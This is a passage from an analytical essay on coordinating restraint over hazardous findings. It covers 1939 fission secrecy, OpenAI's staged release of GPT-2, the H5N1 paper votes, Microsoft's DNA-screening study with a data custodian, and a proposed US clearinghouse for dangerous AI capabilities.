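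Szilard's low standing probably didn't help him persuade others to hold back. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes him as a guest at Columbia for three months who paid for his experiments with borrowed money.

A press error also contributed to Joliot's refusal. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported the Carnegie group's neutrons in February, and in March it described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work. But the Carnegie group had seen a different kind of neutron, which emerges seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. The US government's wartime history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead reports that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement to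 withhold results. Weart's version looks better supported, since the French cable mentions Science Service by name.

The French refusal to hold back fits the unilateralist's curse only partly, because the French acted in part for priority and funding rather than the common good. But they also honestly judged that a bomb was remote, as did physicists better known than Szilard.

The French also believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, so their silence would achieve little. Weart found that only one other group was doing a similar experiment at the time, the Columbia group, which had already held back its papers. In the model, for a finding with V* = −1, one group's silence changes the outcome 84.1% of the time when there are two groups, but only 3.8% of the time when there are twenty. Other laboratories would have caught up eventually, but the French may well have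 been able to delay the news.

Their April paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote separately to the War Office. The paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to go ahead with publication.

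One refusal was therefore enough, and it did more damage than the model predicts. In the model, agents who decide against acting stay silent whatever the others do, but the French refusal in 1939 also released the Americans from their promise.

### Rotblat's decision to speak

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised independently in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues cite him as a possible case of the curse. He first vowed to tell nobody, and they think it plausible that other physicists did the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that speaking was in the public interest. He confided in colleagues and, in their account, unilaterally triggered Britain's bomb project.

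That last claim seems too strong. Thomson had taken steps to warn the British government months earlier, after reading the French paper, so Rotblat was at most one of several people who pushed Britain towards building a bomb.

Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. He had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Szilard's friends were just as afraid of Germany. If that fear was exaggerated, they all shared the error, and Rotblat would not have corrected it by consulting a few more physicists in his position.

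### Breit's committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to address secrecy. He even suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers, since they were giving up a chance to make their names. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

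Szilard went on asking people one at a time, with some success. He withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. Fermi and Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard wanted the figure kept secret, but he complied when Pegram asked. At Princeton, Louis Turner had written a paper that pointed to the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Turner had not realised this, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

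This worked only when Szilard heard about a paper in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, who had seen uranium turn into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had missed the connection with fission, so they had no reason to hesitate.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better method that spring when he proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set one up for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. According to the Smyth Report, journal editors who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee. He usually circulated it to the other five subcommittee members and told the editor what they had decided.

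The subcommittee let harmless papers through and restricted sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Weart writes that Breit had all American fission research under censorship within a few weeks. The government took no part, and nobody was legally bound to cooperate.

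Breit's terms were much like those in Weisskopf's cable, but the 1939 plan required the consent of every laboratory that could do the experiment, while Breit needed the consent of a few journal editors. Nearly all important American physics papers already went through one of them, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. An author who disagreed with the subcommittee could no longer get a paper published just by mailing it in. The reviewers could also catch a danger that the authors had missed, as McMillan and Abelson had missed the danger in their own paper.

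The war also helped, though it is hard to say how much. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit while German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army, and said he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The committee's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar body would work in peacetime.

The fission case also provides little evidence about cooperation between countries. Breit dealt with American journals, the other countries that kept quiet had their own wartime reasons, and no shared body oversaw them all.

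Secrecy may still have mattered a great deal. German scientists wrongly concluded from later experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure for carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, Fermi limited the harm done by Joliot's 1939 publication when he reluctantly withheld the carbon figure in 1940.

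### What the silence revealed

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything. In early 1942 he searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. (The gap was slightly shorter, since the neptunium letter had appeared in June 1940.) Flerov inferred that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

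His own discovery had also met with silence. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, recalled that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb, according to the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, which quotes him.

Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but his letter may not have changed much. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, it is unclear whether the letter made a difference by itself. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, an academic review of the same book, argues that the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, first drew Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. An archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov to Beria credits both scientists and spies for the small programme Stalin started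 in late 1942 or early 1943.

Flerov could infer from the censorship of fission research that a project existed, but not that carbon worked as a moderator or that plutonium was worth making.

Flerov could infer something from the silence only because physicists had published so much before it. An evaluator that reports a biological-weapons test for every new model and then skips one gives readers the same kind of clue. It could avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of result to withhold, and withholding them even when they are reassuring, though the public would lose some useful information.

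### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

The 2019 case concerned a model rather than a finding about one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could often continue for a page or more in fairly coherent English.

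OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts and spam. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

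Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers mostly reacted badly. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

OpenAI disclosed its capability finding on the first day, with scores and samples, but held back the means of using the capability. The paper also described roughly how to build such a model, so the outcome depended on whether other researchers would build and release their own version.

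### Two replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to replicate GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money, with free computing from a Google research programme. In early June he announced that he would release his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He argued at length that releasing it could help society confront online misinformation, and he asked readers to show him where he was wrong.

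Three OpenAI employees talked to Leahy for about an hour. He found them open and respectful, and learned that the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Shlegeris argued that somebody would some day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need a settled habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. This argument persuaded Leahy, though it had little to do with GPT-2. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model, although he still stood by most of his original case.

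Leahy had less to give up than he had thought. His *Addendum* (2019) reports that on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, while GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. He still thought it might save somebody time in training a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message. He later described his decision not to release it as mostly symbolic. His case is therefore good evidence that a public appeal for counterarguments can change somebody's mind, but weaker evidence about what people will do when they hold something valuable.

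By August OpenAI was fairly optimistic. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Other developers had copied its approach of releasing small versions first. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It found the conversations awkward, because they meant talking candidly about unreleased systems and it often wasn't clear whom to approach.

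Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce. They had reproduced it with no previous experience in language modelling and about $50,000 worth of computing, so they reasoned that an overwhelming number of others could too. They also argued that models of this kind were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so a public copy would help defenders.

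This is the "someone else will publish anyway" argument again, with a much sounder premise than in Paris. The defensive benefit is a separate reason that could justify release even if nobody else was about to publish. Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators, without success. But their questions were about technical details, so we can't know whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds.

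Persuading only some groups to hold back does little when many could release. If twenty independent groups are considering a harmful release with V* = −1, each has a 15.9% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 96.8%. If persuasion stops half of the groups that would have gone ahead, those chances fall to 7.9% and about 81%. Persuasion would have to work about 97% of the time to bring the chance of any release below 10%. With two groups, it would have to work a little over two-thirds of the time.

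### What the delay achieved

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. Larger models had come out since August, but OpenAI kept to its release plan to give later developers a test case. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI acknowledged that motivated actors could build such models without its help.

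The harm from an early release would probably have been small. Clark (2024), one of the OpenAI staff who announced the decision, writes in *GPT-2 five years later* that all the misuses OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came far later. If V* was close to zero, or even positive, Gokaslan and Cohen did little or no damage, and OpenAI's caution disadvantaged researchers who could have used the model.

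Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can check this, but it is more credible because it reflects badly on his own decision. If he is right, appealing for restraint in public, rather than in private as Szilard did, can increase the number of groups able to act alone.

The replicators did not need a journal editor's approval, since anyone can post a model online. Google came closest to being a gatekeeper, because its research programme provided the computing for both replications. Leahy was surprised at how readily the programme gave him what he asked for, with no formal application. A rule in that programme could probably have stopped both projects, but not for long. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*,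 a short commentary on Clark's essay, puts the later cost at around $20. Much larger models were openly available by then, and open-weight models far stronger than GPT-2 are now common.

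## An expert board votes on publication: the H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

Gregory Breit's committee reviewed physics papers in wartime, when most authors accepted the need for secrecy. In late 2011 the US government asked a standing board of experts to do a similar job in peacetime for two papers on bird flu, one of them from abroad. The board voted twice, and its second vote reversed the first.

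By early 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected about 600 people and killed more than half of them. Most had caught it from birds, since the virus did not spread easily between people. Health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two virologists to investigate, Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their teams each made a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people.

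Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so the finding itself was already public. The dispute was about the details that would let others repeat the work.

### The first vote

Ehrlich (2014), who served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, describes in *H5N1* how the papers reached the board. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Most members were scientists, but the board also had experts in law and national security.

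Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes the board's deliberations. Eight members received the papers in October, and the rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government announced this advice on 20 December.

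The members explained their recommendation in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had made it unanimously, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

Such agreement would be surprising if the members had judged independently. In the model, 22 independent voters would all oppose publication only about 2% of the time if V* = −1, and about 60% of the time if V* = −2. So either the members saw a very large harm, or they had influenced each other. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first very uncomfortable with removing information, but the evidence his colleagues assembled changed his mind. Deliberation should work this way, but such influence also means that the 22 votes carried less information than 22 independent opinions would have.

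The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). US law at the time also didn't stop researchers from posting such work online themselves, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Both teams still reluctantly followed the board's advice, and both journals held the papers. It helped that only two teams and two journals had to cooperate.

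The arrangement also differed from the majority-vote norm, in which the people able to act vote and agree to abide by the result. The people able to publish the H5N1 papers had no vote and had not agreed to follow the board's decision. The advantage was that the board members were not voting on their own papers.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year. US agencies that funded such work also observed the halt, so an American researcher who broke it would have had trouble funding the experiments. The halt covered new research rather than the two finished papers, but it gave governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) time to discuss the papers.

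### A different group in Geneva

The WHO brought together 22 people on 16 and 17 February. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, officials from the NIH institute that had funded the research, and Paul Keim, the US board's acting chair. The guest list was mostly virologists, with one expert on research ethics, according to WKAR's *The 'WHO's Who' Of Virologists Meet To Talk Bird Flu In Geneva* (2012).

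The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported two dissenters, Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the funding institute. (*One Study, Two Paths*, a later article, has all 22 participants signing a call for full publication. The CIDRAP report seems more reliable here, because it draws on the WHO's own briefing on the day the meeting ended.)

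Membership probably explains part of the difference between the Geneva meeting and the US board. Bostrom and colleagues warned that a vote among those able to act may lean towards action, and the Geneva meeting was close to such a vote. In *Deadly bird flu studies stay secret for now* (2012), a Reuters story carried by NewsDay, a scientist close to the US board complained that flu researchers with "a vested interest" had dominated the meeting. But Fauci opposed publishing the two studies in full even though his institute had paid for both.

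The Geneva group also knew more, because Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone before. The group's task was narrower too. The WHO asked for practical solutions to the question of access and told participants to leave the broader social and scientific questions for another meeting. Once they agreed that nobody could quickly set up a way to share the details selectively, they had to choose between publishing everything and keeping useful data from health officials.

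### Why restricted sharing failed

The US board had always wanted vaccine researchers and the laboratories that track wild flu viruses to have the details, even if the papers left them out. In December the government promised to build a secure system for sharing them, but by March it had given up.

Export law was a large part of the problem. Countries control exports of information that could help someone make weapons, but they normally exempt basic research. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the American exemption applies only while researchers share their results openly. The two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit access. Both US and Dutch controls applied, and scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Even the US board needed special licences from both governments before foreign experts could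 read the revised papers at its March meeting. The experts got paper copies and had to return them.

Many of the people who most needed the data worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating in poultry. The attempt to protect the details therefore created a legal barrier to sharing them with people the plan was meant to serve.

There were other difficulties:

- Freedom-of-information laws in some receiving countries could have forced the details into the open.
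- No agency wanted to run the system, according to Kenneth Berns, a member of the US board.
- Nobody had settled who would qualify for access or who would decide.
- Some participants in Geneva thought that skilled scientists could work out what the authors had removed, since the research methods were not new.

A recent diplomatic agreement made the plan to restrict the data harder to defend. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO member states had agreed that countries would share flu samples and receive a share of the benefits in return. To officials in a country such as Indonesia, the plan sounded like a way to withhold the data from them.

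Several of these problems came from starting too late. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government work out ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication, but little came of it. The government then had to invent a system in weeks while two journals waited. Partial disclosure is only an option if somebody has already built the means of carrying it out. (Researchers in a 2025 biosecurity study gave that job to a third party.)

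### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read revised papers, questioned both authors, and heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild. They also received a classified security briefing. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, told them that a system of selective release could not be ready quickly. The papers could therefore only be published in full or not at all.

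NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) confirms that all the members present favoured publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority also said that Fouchier should leave out any further information that would help somebody make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

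Some of the twelve changed their minds about the danger because of the new information, but their options had also changed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the loss of the middle option was one big reason for the new result, and Keim and several others still thought controlled access would have been best. Voters can only choose among the options they are given, and NIH officials had told the board that the most popular one was unavailable.

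The margin on Fouchier's paper was also less decisive than it looks. If publication made no difference on balance, and eighteen independent voters were each equally likely to favour or oppose it, at least twelve would favour it about 12% of the time. These voters had heard the same presentations, so their votes were probably not fully independent. A unanimity rule would have blocked the paper.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, argued in a leaked letter to the NIH that the presentations were slanted and the agenda "one-sided". *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. He said that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. Nobody from front-line flu surveillance spoke, although surveillance was the main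 benefit claimed for publication. The NIH replied that it had not designed the agenda to produce any particular outcome. It also said, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, that the board's task was to judge the revised papers rather than reconsider the originals.

Whether or not Osterholm was right about the agenda, the board's structure made such a complaint likely. The NIH had funded both studies, managed the board and funded some of its members' own research. Imperiale admitted it had crossed his mind that he might offend his funder, but said he followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Ehrlich, who also voted against Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, and limiting the funding agency's part in discussions of research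 it had paid for.

A majority vote can't correct an error that all the voters share, and a party with a stake in the outcome can pass its own error on to all of them by choosing who speaks to them.

### The Dutch export licence

On 20 April Collins and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. Kawaoka needed no further approval, and *Nature* published his paper on 2 May. Fouchier still needed permission from his own government.

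The row in the United States had surprised Dutch officials, and many of them wanted to stop publication. They had no law for that purpose, so they turned to European export controls, under which Fouchier would need a licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. The rules exempted basic research with no specific practical aim. Fouchier said his work qualified, but he had also promoted its practical value for surveillance and vaccines, and the ministry decided that the exemption did not apply.

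Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he told *Nature* the First Amendment would protect *Science* once it had the manuscript, and the Dutch government could then do nothing to stop publication. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April, the day after the government met scientists and security experts in The Hague, and got the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

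The licence therefore gave one minister a separate veto over a paper that twelve American voters had approved, which is the spoiler case. In the model, two independent reviewers who must both approve would block a useful paper (V* = +1) 29.2% of the time. The Dutch review was not fully independent, though. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the minister, Henk Bleker, cited the American board's advice among his reasons. This made a conflict between the two governments less likely, but it also made the second review less likely to catch a mistake in the first.

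The veto applied to Fouchier but not to Kawaoka, so a refusal would have kept one set of details secret while *Nature* published another. It would also have lost most of its effect once Fouchier's manuscript reached an American journal.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had no case. The court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. In the presentation *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the Dutch research ethics specialist van der Bruggen (2015) noted that the legal basis was still unclear. The Dutch academy of sciences had proposed a small permanent board to advise on such research, but the government preferred to rely on its existing offices.

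### Surveillance against misuse

The argument for publication was that a similar virus might evolve naturally. If laboratories knew which genetic changes to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in birds or pigs earlier, and governments could choose better vaccines to stockpile. By March, new field data had made this knowledge seem more useful to the board's majority. The majority also thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that withholding them would damage the international cooperation on which flu surveillance depends.

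The six dissenters replied that Fouchier's paper did provide such a means. The harm could be a pandemic, and publication could not be undone. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Osterholm added that experts at the UN's food agency and elsewhere had told him the data would not fundamentally change practice in affected countries without major new resources.

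The two sides disagreed less about the benefits for surveillance than the vote suggests. The majority wrote that confirming these benefits would take more research, and the minority accepted that there might be some. They disagreed more sharply about the risk of misuse, and neither side could test its view unless someone misused the research, which everyone wanted to prevent.

The argument continued despite later reviews. In 2014, after safety lapses at US government laboratories, one group of scientists called for an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits of creating potential pandemic viruses. A rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They added that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because its results were often unexpected. By then the debate had largely shifted from the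 risk of terrorists using published papers to the risk of viruses escaping from laboratories.

US policy also moved to an earlier stage of research. A policy issued during the March 2012 meeting required agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they funded. The first search flagged only ten projects, seven of them on influenza, according to NHPR's *First Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies Is Published* (2012). Under 2013 rules for H5N1 research, the health department could fund experiments like Fouchier's only if it expected that the researchers could share the results widely. This puts the decision before the experiment, when there are no results to keep secret and the funder can refuse to pay. But as Epstein notes, these rules and their successors cover only research that the US government funds.

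## Giving findings to a third party: a 2025 biosecurity study and a proposed clearinghouse

The H5N1 board had to choose between full publication and none, because nobody had built a way to share the details selectively. One way is to give the sensitive part of a finding to a custodian, a third party that passes it only to people who need it. A Microsoft-led team set up a custodian for a biosecurity study that *Science* published in 2025. A year earlier, policy researchers had proposed that the US government run a much larger one for findings about AI models.

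### A weakness in DNA screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who use software to check orders for anything dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software did not reliably detect.

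The suppliers and the makers of the screening software could fix this weakness, but only if somebody told them in some detail what was wrong, and Microsoft could not fix it without them. The design tools were open-source, so other researchers could have found and published the same weakness at any time.

The team's summary page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first report on the problem to 27 October 2023. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote it. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Horvitz says the work began as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A small group at the workshop recognised the weakness as a "zero-day", a security term for a flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders have a fix.

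For ten months the team worked confidentially with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the screening tools and write patches for them. Microsoft dates the public preprint to December 2024, more than thirteen months after the first report. *Science* published the final paper ten months after the preprint. Horvitz calls the work a two-year confidential project, but only the details remained secret after the preprint revealed that the weakness existed.

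Several people who could fix the problem became co-authors. They work for two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and for organisations that develop screening software, such as Battelle. Including them probably helped to keep the flaw secret. The suppliers had a commercial reason to patch their software before anyone announced the flaw, and their scientists would share the credit when the paper came out. By contrast, Joliot's group in 1939 had expected to lose credit and funding by waiting to publish.

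### Who may see the data

The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold back anything that might help an attacker.

The team published the paper but deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts judges the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

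Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material when the risk has fallen, though Microsoft mentions no fixed date. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organisation will take over. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently.

These arrangements address many of the problems that ended the plan to share the H5N1 data. Microsoft's team also had many months to prepare them, rather than a few weeks. The editors of *Science* accepted the scheme, and Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

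IBBIS is less independent than the term "third party" suggests. The paper's second author, Tessa Alexanian, works there, as Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page shows. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that IBBIS also produces its own free screening software. The endowment is better for its independence than a yearly grant, because IBBIS doesn't have to please the donor to get next year's money. Still, a critic who suspects the patches work badly has to request the data from an organisation that took part in the study.

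### How well the fix worked

The patches worked well against the tools of the time. The 2024 preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched software detected on average 97% of the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals and missed about 3%. The team judged which proteins were likely to work using computer predictions rather than laboratory tests.

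In July 2026 much the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of four patched screening tools. Two handled it without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. The team concluded that patched software is effective against the design tools now in wide use, but that much better design tools would defeat it. Researchers have started work on a different kind of screening, but it is not ready for use. The team again left its sensitive data with IBBIS.

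A patch also protects only the orders screened with it, so a supplier that never installed it became easier to exploit once the weakness was public. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, screening was largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement, although recent US policy has tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen.

In the model, the patches changed the value of disclosure, V*. Before the patches, announcing the weakness would mostly have helped attackers. Afterwards, an announcement could warn the remaining suppliers and prompt research on better screening, at much lower risk. The custodian then handled the details, which were still hazardous.

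This worked because the weakness had a fix. Many findings about AI models, especially open-weight ones, have no fix, so a custodian might have to hold the method for years.

### A clearinghouse for AI capabilities

Microsoft's team built its scheme for a single study. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent, central clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to people able to respond. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed loosely from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public. They wanted to give responders as much time as possible before a capability became public.

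If Congress agreed, developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report to the clearinghouse. Contracted evaluators, government institutes and independent researchers could report too, and whistleblowers would get legal protection and a channel staffed by people who understand AI. In one of the proposal's examples, outside researchers tell the developer, which must then tell the clearinghouse. If the developer doesn't, the researchers can report to the clearinghouse themselves.

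Each report would identify the model, list the tests for dangerous capabilities with their results, and describe the developer's safeguards. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, because these are trade secrets and a thief could use them to build a rival model.

The proposal is least specific about what should trigger a report. It covers capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Many of the interviewed experts thought such definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues want NIST, the US standards agency, to agree on thresholds with developers and researchers. They suggest adapting a system that US cybersecurity officials use for software flaws. It sorts flaws by features such as their likely effect on the public and assigns each category an action,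 such as tracking the flaw or acting on it immediately.

Words like "high" would still be ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one person might use "high" for a capability expected to cause ten deaths and another for one expected to cause a thousand. An evaluator with a borderline finding would have to decide for itself whether to report it, and most of the harm from the curse comes from such findings.

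The clearinghouse would then triage the reports. O'Brien and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and budgeted for 15 staff and about $8 million a year. Developers, known experts and established evaluators could get an electronic signature that marked their reports as high priority. This would save time, but it would put an unknown researcher's important finding behind a well-known researcher's minor one.

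Staff would identify the kind of risk described in each report and send the report to a standing working group, which could include companies and civil society as well as government agencies. The table lists the proposed leads.

| Risk | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
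| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception, persuasion and manipulation | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Models acting autonomously | The clearinghouse itself |

The clearinghouse would keep the last category because no existing agency was an obvious fit.

A working group would verify the finding and plan a response. For example, it might ask the developer to restrict access to the model, or use the model to find and repair weaknesses in power stations before attackers could exploit them. If a capability threatened hundreds of deaths or more, the President and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

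### The same weakness as a hypothetical case

One of the proposal's two worked examples happens to resemble the real case. It describes a hypothetical AI tool for biological design that, among other dangers, makes DNA screening less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues published the proposal in June 2024, while the Microsoft team's work was still confidential.

The general idea was therefore public before the preprint came out. Confidentiality protected only the evidence that the weakness was real and the details of how to exploit it. Those were probably still worth protecting, since an attacker learns more from a demonstration than from a hypothetical.

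In the imagined case, the report goes from the researchers to the developer, then to the clearinghouse, and then to a working group led by the health or defence department. The group confirms the finding in a military laboratory. DNA suppliers improve their screening only as part of the longer-term response. Microsoft's team went to the suppliers much earlier in the process and wrote the patches with them.

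The direct route looks better for this finding, but it relied on Microsoft having the right contacts and on money for an endowment. A graduate student who found the same thing might not know whom to call. O'Brien and colleagues warn that researchers without a channel they trust may publish too early, and a clearinghouse would at least give them somewhere to report their findings. It could also draw on government laboratories and classified intelligence, which a private team usually can't use.

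### From a clearinghouse to a fusion center

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) condensed the proposal into a memo for Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. They proposed putting the clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving some test results from developers under a 2023 executive order. They warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

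Two years after the memo, the US government and AI companies still had no established channel for sharing information about biological risks, according to Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to direct the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. She wrote it after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for over two weeks in June 2026. In her view, both sides improvised the rules because they had no shared facts or standard process.

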